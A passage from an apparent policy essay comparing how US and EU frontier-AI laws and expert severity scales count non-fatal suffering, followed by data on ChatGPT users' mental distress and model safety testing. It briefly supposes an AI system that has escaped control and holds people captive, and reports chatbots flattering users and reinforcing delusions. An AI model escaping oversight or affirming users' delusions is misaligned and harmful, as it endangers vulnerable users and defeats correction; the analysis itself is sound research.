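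In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act follows the same model. According to the July 2026 summary, Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill keeps the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, the single-incident requirement and the four crimes. It also adds cyber weapons to the biological and other weapons that a model might help with, so an attack by human hackers could count if a model gave them assistance they could not find publicly. California's law covers cyberattacks mainly when the model acts on its own.

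*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left out the single-incident limit. Without that limit, casualties and damage could add up over months or years to reach the threshold.

Two proposals from late 2026 may depend less on a count of casualties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This wording could cover suffering, since a danger can be serious without being lethal, but the word "immediate" would probably exclude misery that builds up slowly. Jacobs calls the proposal a floor that states could exceed, so a state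 could add such harms itself.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. The newsletter Transformer reported that the bill would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The definition of danger would then matter more than in California, where the main duties are to disclose and report. If the definition covered only deaths and property damage, officials might have no grounds to reject a model whose only foreseeable harm was widespread suffering.

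### The European list

The EU's AI Act uses the concept of systemic risk to regulate the most capable general-purpose models. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that build on them. It must also significantly affect the EU market, because of either the models' reach or harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

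The EU definition has no casualty threshold. It also covers harms that American definitions omit, because fundamental rights in EU law include liberty, freedom from torture, and respect for mental as well as physical integrity. Imprisoning 100,000 people would violate their rights even if they all survived in good physical health.

The Act separately defines a serious incident, which developers of models with systemic risk must report. An incident qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to the death of even one person, "serious harm to a person's health", serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

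The Act's list of definitions does not include "health", but the lawmakers evidently had mental health in mind, since the preamble describes the harm that AI can cause as physical, psychological, societal or economic. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its rules on reporting incidents state that serious harm to health can be mental or physical. SB 53 has no comparable sentence, so it is unclear whether mental harm counts under the California law.

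Independent experts drafted the Code. Appendix 1 of its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, repeats the Act's five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives examples for developers to consider, including risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, and risks from concentrated power. The examples also include risks to non-human welfare, so a developer who follows the Code has to at least consider outcome D, the suffering of a billion farmed animals.

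### From a broad list to four mandatory risks

A developer first lists the risks that its model might pose, using the five types and the examples. It then analyses whether each risk meets the definition of systemic risk, considering features such as how fast the harm would spread and how hard it would be to reverse. Finally, it decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

Four risks skip this selection, because everyone who signs the chapter must treat them as systemic:

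- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

Most of the work comes after this selection. For each systemic risk, the developer must write scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that considers public mental health and non-human welfare and concludes that neither is systemic for its model can skip these steps for both. OpenAI's compliance document lists only the four mandatory risks.

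For many forms of suffering, the hardest requirement to meet is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A farm can use a cheap, simple program to pack hens more tightly or cut the staff who look after them, and a companion chatbot can make its users lonelier without running on the most advanced model. However severe the harm, it does not meet the requirement if less capable models could also cause it. California's marginal-risk principle and OpenAI's requirement that an outcome be "net new" have a similar effect.

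This is a sensible rule for deciding what frontier developers should work on, because restricting large models will not prevent a harm that small models can cause just as easily. But the rule protects victims only if another law covers the small models.

### How the test outcomes fare

| Outcome | California and New York | EU, serious incident | EU, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack kills 1,000 | Yes, if the model's role is on the list | Yes | Yes, if it falls under one of the four mandatory risks |
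| B: 100,000 in severe distress for ten years | Unlikely | Probably | Developer must consider it, but assessment is mandatory only through loss of control or manipulation |
| C: ten million with moderate depression | Almost certainly not | Only for serious cases that someone can trace to AI | Developer must consider it, but may rule it out |
| D: a billion farmed animals suffer | No | Not for the suffering itself | Developer must consider it, but would probably rule it out |

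Even outcome A does not always qualify in the United States. If a model helped someone plan a bombing that killed a thousand people with conventional explosives, the deaths would exceed the casualty threshold, but the model would not have helped with a listed weapon or acted on its own. The list of conduct therefore excludes some mass killings as well as most non-lethal suffering.

Coverage of B depends largely on who the captors are. If an AI system has escaped control and is itself holding people, the American definition might cover the confinement, and the European Code requires an assessment. If a government is responsible, both approaches have gaps. California exempts lawful federal activity, and the AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU definition also requires a significant effect on the EU market, so holding people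 captive in a distant country might not qualify.

Outcome C shows how differently the two approaches treat scale. An incident that crushed the legs of 51 people would exceed California's casualty threshold, but ten million people with moderate depression would not reach it unless their condition counted as a serious injury. Under the EU's incident rules, one person's serious mental illness can qualify. However, depression has many causes, and few patients could show that an AI system was responsible for theirs.

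A weakness of the EU approach is that it includes suffering without specifying how much weight it should get. Raman and colleagues do much the same when they recommend that thresholds account for quality of life. Developers must estimate severity, but the Code has no common scale for comparing years of distress with deaths. One company could therefore treat B as worse than A while another treated B as trivial, and both could be following the Code.

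### The case for countable thresholds

Legal certainty is the main argument for the American approach. People should be able to tell what the law requires before they act, especially when the state can punish them for breaking it. In California, a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A numerical threshold also prevents officials from deciding, after an unpopular product launch, that widespread unhappiness was a catastrophe.

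Industry groups thought even SB 53 was too vague. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complaining that the definition lacks "clear and objective thresholds" and leaves room for subjective interpretation by whistleblowers and regulators. The bill already contained the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the group objected to uncertainty about which harms a model was likely to cause and to "highly abstract" risks such as loss of control.

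The complaint exposes a limit of the certainty argument, because the numbers make only one part of the definition certain. Most duties under SB 53 apply before any disaster, when a company must judge whether a risk is foreseeable and whether its model would contribute materially to the harm. Those judgements are no more exact than a judgement about severe distress.

Deaths are easier to prove than suffering, which is a stronger reason to prefer them as a measure. A coroner can usually establish that someone died and often why, while a psychiatrist who diagnoses depression may be unable to say what caused it. But California courts and agencies already handle psychiatric injury. Under the state's workers' compensation law, an employee generally needs a diagnosed mental disorder that causes disability or requires treatment, and must show that work was its predominant cause. Legislators could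 adapt this test by counting people with a diagnosed disorder caused by an AI incident. Such cases could be counted, but the test would miss much suffering, including that of people who never see a doctor.

A short list of harms also limits the burden on companies. The Chamber of Progress argued that SB 53 already forced developers to spend time on hypothetical risks, and legislators had made many concessions to get the bill passed. A broad clause on mental harm might have lost the bill the support it needed to pass. A narrow definition can also help people who worry about other harms, because SB 53 bars cities and counties from making new rules specifically about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A broader definition would have extended that ban to more harms.

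These arguments support a precise threshold for suffering more than they support having no threshold. They also explain why the EU's drafters ended up with a short list of four mandatory risks. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the phrase "society as a whole" gives them little idea of what to test. The list gives developers some of the certainty that numerical thresholds provide in the American laws.

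### The dispute over fundamental rights

Civil-society groups thought this certainty came with weaker protection for fundamental rights. Early drafts of the Code listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. Critics, including the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become optional.

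The text of the AI Act supports the critics. Its definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights alongside public health and safety and does not rank them lower. The preamble also mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it describes the systemic risks of general-purpose models. On this view, a code meant to help companies comply with the Act should not let them treat fundamental rights as optional.

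The drafters could reply that, under the same definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, while discrimination often comes from ordinary systems that screen job applicants or assess loans. EU equality law already prohibits much of this discrimination, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The final Code also requires developers to look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and to report the results to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them.

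This answer works reasonably well for discrimination, because other laws cover it. But specificity can't fully explain the shortlist. People manipulated large populations long before advanced AI, yet harmful manipulation is one of the four mandatory risks, presumably because the drafters thought that advanced models could make it much worse. Advanced models might also make surveillance and mass detention much worse, since these have always needed large numbers of informers and guards. The rights to liberty and mental integrity are the clearest reason to assess the risk of an outcome like B. Under the Code, the developer decides whether that reason is sufficient, though the AI Office may ask questions about the decision.

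## Severity scales used by AI risk researchers

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers no common scale of severity, but AI risk researchers have built scales for comparing deaths, lost money, violated rights and unemployment. Two of the most detailed come from a 2026 survey of experts and a 2025 adaptation of a nuclear engineering method. A disaster that kills nobody can score highly on both scales, but neither includes pain or distress.

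### How 272 experts rated AI risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, from biased decisions to AI-enabled weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could explain them. In October and November, they saw the whole group's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements caused only by misreading them.

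Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, experts spread 100 points across five severity levels to show how likely each level of harm was by 2030. They did this once assuming no new precautions and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

The scale describes each level for ten types of harm. These four matter most here:

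| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Limited restrictions at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
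| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations or near-total suppression, affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Complete abolition of rights, or a global human rights catastrophe | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

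The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination and privacy. Saeri and colleagues wanted a scale that could apply to psychological harm too, but none of the ten columns measures pain or distress, or how long either lasts. In the physical column, severe injuries without deaths are "minor" no matter how many people suffer them, unless "casualties" at the higher levels includes the injured.

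The columns draw on *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The framework separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly or which has no material effect. Distress would mostly count as intangible. The framework is modular, so users can add their own categories.

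MIT researchers have since added a severity scale for psychological harm, closely related to the one the 272 experts used. Their *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents on ten categories based on CSET's taxonomy, plus psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Because the tracker rates incidents one at a time, it misses harm that builds up across many events.

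### What the experts concluded

The five highest-rated risks in a world without new precautions were almost level:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
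| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic precautions, five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at about 12%. Centralised power was at about 11%, as was the risk of inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%.

These figures look less startling given how many ways a risk can reach the top level. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm by the most severe one. A loss of $100 billion is therefore rated as catastrophic as a million deaths, which implies a price of $100,000 per death. The levels in OpenAI's two documents imply about $100 million and $20 million per death. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks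 already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. Forecasting tournaments that reserved "catastrophic" for far deadlier events, such as 800 million deaths, put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%.

When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth, though it ranked twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have picked prominent risks outside their own field, or that they had concerns the scale does not fully capture. The scale's lack of a column for distress would fit the second explanation, but the study does not show which explanation is correct.

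Experts also rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, but Saeri and colleagues left these out of their main rankings. The severity scale has no column for harm to AI systems, so they told experts to adapt the human rights column, which the experts found difficult. The ratings were low, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. They think the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

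### Why levels cannot simply be added

The five levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks outcomes without measuring the distances between them. Places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have finished a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. Finishing times are cardinal, because they measure how far apart the runners were. Counts of deaths and dollars are cardinal too, but sorting them into levels discards the size of the differences between them.

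A mean severity score treats the levels as evenly spaced. Suppose one risk is certain to cause "substantial" physical harm, which is at most 99 casualties, and another has an even chance of causing no harm or killing more than a million people. Both have a mean score of 3, although the second would kill over 500,000 people on average. One expert in the Delphi study thought there was roughly a one-in-a-million chance of creating AI systems that can suffer, and that their suffering might then exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. If the expert assigned all the remaining probability to "negligible", the mean severity would be about 1.000004.

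Levels from different columns also can't be meaningfully added, because the numbers 1 to 5 only show the order of the levels. Suppose event X reaches level 4 for rights and level 3 for financial loss, while event Y reaches level 5 for privacy and level 2 for physical harm. Both total 7. If the levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, Y would be worse, by 18 to 12, but if they were numbered 1, 5, 8, 10 and 11, X would be worse, by 18 to 16. All three numberings keep the levels in the same order, and the scale gives no reason to prefer one of them. A meaningful total needs weights for the different kinds of loss, like a, b and c in the general harm function.

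MIT FutureTech's highest-level rule does not add across columns, but it still depends on level 5 being about as bad in one column as in another. Saeri and colleagues have doubts about this and suggest that authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime becomes impossible to remove, may belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths instead of one million.

Some researchers prefer to rank harms by severity rather than score them. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that precise severity scores are often arbitrary, noting that the curators of one incident database often rate the same incident differently. They rank harms in real incidents by severity, then measure how concentrated each category is, meaning whether its cases cluster in a few neighbouring severity levels or spread evenly across them. They use a variant of the Gini coefficient, which economists use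 to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need the most urgent attention.

Ranking suits distress because people can often agree that one condition is worse than another without agreeing on how much worse it is. But a ranking isn't enough to decide trade-offs between severity and the number of people affected. It can show that a year of outcome B (confinement) is worse than a year of outcome C (depression), but not whether it is more than ten times worse, as it would have to be for B to outweigh C.

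### Six levels built from death counts

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that engineers use to estimate the chance of rare disasters such as damage to a reactor core. Assessors trace the steps by which an AI system could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and record their reasoning. They rate severity on a six-level scale, and a table combines that rating with likelihood to give a risk level from 0 to 9.

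Wisakanto and colleagues set the death counts first, by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each is the sum of the two before it), starting from 21:

- 21
- 21 × 34 = 714
- 714 × 55 = 39,270
- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

Rounded, these products are the boundaries between the six levels. The gaps grow so quickly because Wisakanto and colleagues expect harm from AI to cascade through society, so that it may end as anything from a local accident to a threat to civilisation. They then translated the deaths into what they call "isolevels", meaning equally severe amounts of other harms:

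| Level | Deaths (at least) | Damage (at least) | People unemployed for a year or more (at least) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | Multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | Plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | Second World War |
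| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn a living | Third World War |

Further categories cover geopolitics, the wider economy, the environment and social disruption. At most levels, one death equals $10 million of damage or about 300 people out of work for a year. Of the three entries that don't fit this pattern, two are probably misprints: $40 billion at level 4, where the pattern would give $400 billion, and 15,000 unemployed at level 5, which is fewer than at level 3. The third is $400 trillion at level 6, where the pattern would give $5,000 trillion, perhaps because $5,000 trillion is more than all the wealth in the world.

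A scale that starts from deaths can still include non-fatal harm; for example, Brexit shares a level with the Iraq War. But every other harm has to be converted into an equivalent number of deaths, and Wisakanto and colleagues provide no conversion for pain or distress. In terms of the harm function, they fixed the weight on deaths, derived the weight on money from it, and never set c, the weight on suffering. An assessor who foresees widespread suffering has to express it as something else, such as damage or social disruption.

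The weight given to unemployment seems to cover the lost pay and little of the unhappiness. If 300 years of unemployment and $10 million of damage are both as bad as one death, a year without work is as bad as about $33,000 of damage, which is close to a modest salary in a rich country.

Still, a measure of suffering could easily fit, as the unemployment column shows. That column already combines a number of people with a length of time, although "a year or more" counts ten years the same as one. A column for severe distress could count person-years and would need only a rough exchange rate between person-years and deaths, because each level covers a wide range. Outcome B, with its million person-years, would be at level 3, which covers 700 to 40,000 deaths, at any rate between 25 and about 1,400 person-years per death. People could therefore disagree more than fiftyfold about how bad distress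 is and still give B the same score. This greatly weakens the objection that nobody can measure suffering precisely enough to put it on a scale.

### Where outcome B lands

On the existing scales, B's score depends heavily on the type of harm an assessor chooses.

| Type of harm | Delphi scale (1 to 5) | Wisakanto and colleagues' scale (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | 1 or 2 | Below level 1 |
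| Lost earnings of $1,000 a year each | 4 | 2 |
| Lost earnings of $50,000 a year each | Between 4 and 5 | 3 or 4, depending on the apparent misprint |
| Unemployment | Not covered | 2, if the captives had jobs |
| Rights | 3 or 4 | Not covered |
| Democracy or social order | 1 to 5, depending on the captor | 3 if the captor imposes martial law |
| Pain and distress | Not covered | Not covered |

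The rights column fits B best. Ten years of confinement is close to a near-total suppression of rights, which is level 4, though 100,000 captives fall between the "thousands" of level 3 and the "hundreds of thousands" of level 4. Under the highest-level rule, most experts would probably call B severe, the same level as the 1,000 deaths in outcome A. Most company frameworks and American laws give B much less weight. However, the captives' distress does not affect the rating. A hundred thousand people under comfortable house arrest would score the same as the same number in agony, and a month of either would score the same as a decade. The survey also covered only harm by 2030, so at most half of a ten-year confinement could count.

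Wisakanto and colleagues have no category for rights, so assessors would have to rate B by other criteria. Judged only by unemployment, B is "tragic", as a plane crash is. But the paper's examples of level 5 include an AI system that enables unprecedented social control and oppression, and an assessor could reasonably see B as an early form of that.

Moving B from severity level 2 to level 5 has the same effect on its overall risk level as making it 10,000 times more likely. At severity level 2, B has an overall risk level of 5 if its chance of happening is between 1% and 10%, while at severity level 5 it has the same risk level with a chance of only one in a million to one in 100,000.

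The scales measure the other non-lethal outcomes less well. Moderate depression in ten million people would count as severe on the Delphi scale if each person lost $100 in treatment costs and missed work, but only because of the money. Neither scale measures the suffering of a billion farmed animals.

### Rights and democracy as stand-ins for suffering

A defender of the Delphi scale could reply that its columns for rights and democracy already cover the political causes of mass suffering. Keeping 100,000 people miserable for ten years usually requires taking away their freedom first, and outsiders can confirm that a prison camp exists more easily than they can confirm how its inmates feel. Rights also protect people who have grown used to mistreatment and no longer report much distress. The results give this reply some support. The experts rated centralised power among the five most severe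 risks, with or without new precautions, and 23.5% of them named it among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

This seems right for deciding whether to worry about dictatorship at all, and adding a column for distress might change little. The column would matter more for comparing one dictatorship with another, because authoritarian lock-in scores 5 whether the regime leaves most of its subjects in peace or tortures them. If lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, much of the reason must be the lives people would lead under it, and those could vary enormously. The high rating for centralised power may also reflect less fear of oppression than it appears to, because the definition the experts saw was about concentrated wealth and power, unfairly shared benefits and growing inequality.

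The reply also works only for suffering with a political cause. Ten million people could become depressed without anyone seizing power, and a product that makes its users miserable may violate none of the rights the scale describes.

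## Mental distress among chatbot users

Some people become severely distressed while using chatbots, and OpenAI has published data on them since 2025. This harm is real and mostly non-fatal, so it can be used to check whether AI developers neglect suffering that does not result in death. Some users develop delusions, which can happen when a chatbot affirms grandiose or paranoid ideas. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* gives users' own accounts of such delusions. Other users confide suicidal plans, or come to depend on a chatbot at the expense of friends and family.

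### OpenAI's estimates

The percentages below are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week, published in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, the minimum for that month given in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025).

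| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total. ChatGPT has since grown to more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the same percentages, about 700,000 people would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

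OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement could shift these estimates a lot, because the signs are rare. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would raise 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users, which would account for most of the 560,000 people in the first row. The system also misses some people and cannot detect distress that users never mention.

The estimates leave out most depression. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are intense emergencies, and reasoned that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. Someone who is miserable for a year but never suicidal, like most of the ten million people in outcome C, may not be counted in any row.

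### Whether chatbots cause the distress

These figures measure how many people express distress to ChatGPT, not how many people it harms. Many users were already distressed. Nearly one in five American adolescents had a major depressive episode in the past year, according to Brown University School of Public Health (2025). Distressed people also seek out chatbots. In a survey by Ueda et al. (2026), people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support, compared with people without such symptoms. People with suicidal thoughts had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users. A chatbot could therefore have unusually distressed heavy users even if it had no effect on anyone's mood.

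A randomised trial can avoid this problem, because chance decides how each person is assigned to use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and others spoke to a more engaging one. The researchers also assigned people to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5.

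Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, so this is only a correlation, and lonely people may simply have talked for longer. A more basic limit here is that the trial's preregistered questions, listed in the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), compare kinds of chatbot use with each other, not with going without a chatbot. They also concern loneliness, socialising and dependence, not depression.

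Chatbots may well help some people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 92% of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots found it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers note that this may reflect flattery more than good advice. Ueda et al. found that 28.4% of respondents who had ever seen a mental health professional felt they went less often after they started using AI for the same purpose. They may have needed less care, or they may have given up care they still needed.

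SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review that catalogued 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots across 119 papers. The reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often problems such as bias and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them) occur and how they affect users. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames much of this gap in knowledge on the companies' secrecy.

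If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning in each week of a year, and each is in severe distress for that whole week, the total is 1.2 million person-years of severe distress. Outcome B, the ten-year confinement of 100,000 people, produces 100,000 person-years each year. The studies so far cannot rule out that chatbots cause a twelfth of this distress, or that they relieve a similar amount. In the first case they would do about as much harm each year as B does, and in the second they would prevent about that much.

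### How OpenAI tests its models

OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the work published in October 2025, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the models' answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that other language models then graded the responses against OpenAI's policies. Clinicians separately compared the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

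| Type of conversation | Compliant responses, August 2025 model | Compliant responses, October 2025 model | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses, while random guesses between two options would agree half the time. Even experts therefore differ a good deal about what counts as a good reply. A score of 92% means that a model usually follows OpenAI's rules, which some clinicians would have written differently.

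OpenAI made the tests for mental health and emotional reliance a standard part of its safety review before release. Its newer tests use simulated users who react to the model over a long conversation, and they grade every reply, while the standard tests grade only the last one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August report on two updated models, 98.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable on mental health and 96.1% on emotional reliance.

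Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm, a statistically significant drop from its predecessor's 96.7%. If every reply had the same, independent chance of failing, about 65% of ten-reply conversations with Sol would contain at least one unacceptable reply, compared with 29% for its predecessor. But real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, and the test cases are much harder than ordinary use. OpenAI released Sol after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to keep monitoring. OpenAI's next major model did better than Sol on all three tests, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

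Independent testing also points to improvement. In August 2026, Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from at least eight developers. GPT-4o and other older models reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with creative writing about it when details suggested that the user was writing about their own suicide.

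The company Mpathic tested six models on role plays by licensed clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious distress. Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026) reports that chatbots often fail to refer users to help even when they recognise distress.

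All these tests grade what a model writes, and none follows real users to find out whether they feel better or worse afterwards. They measure a possible cause of suffering but provide no value for the suffering term in the harm formula. They also concentrate on emergencies, and OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that this had left a gap. Its MentalHealthBench, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, extends testing to everyday stress and difficult relationships. These are closer to the milder suffering in outcome C, but the benchmark still evaluates only the model's responses.

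### Which harms drew a response

Much of the legal pressure on chatbot companies has been over users' deaths. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, a service that offered AI companions, had announced its bankruptcy on 12 October after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy. According to TechSpot, 42 attorneys general later objected to part of the company's sale because they were concerned about the privacy of users' chats.

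By November 2025, OpenAI faced seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT drove users to delusions as well as suicide. OpenAI also tests for delusions and emotional reliance, which are usually not fatal, so a developer does not necessarily wait for a death before acting.

But the measures that go beyond testing mostly aim to prevent deaths and violence. OpenAI built safeguards to alert parents when a teenager might be suicidal, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a test in which they failed. The company has also developed safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. Noticing that a user is slowly becoming depressed would require the same ability. OpenAI currently uses the summaries for self-harm and harm to others, and it mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible areas for expansion.

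### Product safety or catastrophic risk

Developers do not appear to neglect non-fatal suffering. OpenAI counts distressed users, consults clinicians, retrains its models and publishes the results. Its system cards report most of these results under "Health", separately from the "Preparedness" section on catastrophic risks. The separation makes sense because OpenAI can replace a chatbot within weeks if it handles delusions badly, as it did between August and October 2025, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread.

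Crossing one of OpenAI's capability thresholds holds up a release until safeguards are in place, but a bad result under "Health" has less definite consequences. When Sol's self-harm score fell, staff weighed the fall against other evidence and went ahead with the release. They may have been right, but an outsider cannot tell how far the score would have had to fall to stop it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 0.02% of replies from the July version of Sol would break the company's mental health rules, down from 0.03% for the previous model. That rate is low, but if each of a billion weekly users received one reply, about 200,000 replies a week would break the rules.

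A severity threshold like California's counts only harm from a single incident. Harm that a chatbot causes one conversation at a time, such as depression, can therefore never reach the threshold, even if it affects ten million people.

Simply dropping the single-incident rule would not work, however. Among a billion people, far more than 50 will seriously injure themselves in any week, whatever chatbots do. A cumulative threshold that ignored causes would count every popular chatbot, and perhaps every popular search engine, as a catastrophe. It would also penalize developers whose products attract distressed people because the products help them.

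A better threshold would count only the distress that a model adds. OpenAI could estimate this by randomly assigning users to an old or a new model and comparing the share of each group that shows signs of suicidal planning some weeks later. With ten million users in each group, a rise from 0.15% to 0.16% would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Across a billion users, that rise would mean 100,000 more people showing these signs each week. OpenAI already runs online experiments before a release, so it would mainly need to follow users for longer and decide in advance how large an increase is too large.

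Such a comparison would still not show whether people would be better off without any chatbot, and it would wrongly suggest that a model had made users happier if it discouraged them from talking about their feelings. Regular surveys of a sample of users would help with the second problem and would also detect depression that never becomes an emergency. These difficulties justify caution about where to set a threshold for added distress, but they do not justify having no threshold, since OpenAI already considers the same signs reliable enough to guide the training of its models.

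## The UK National Risk Register

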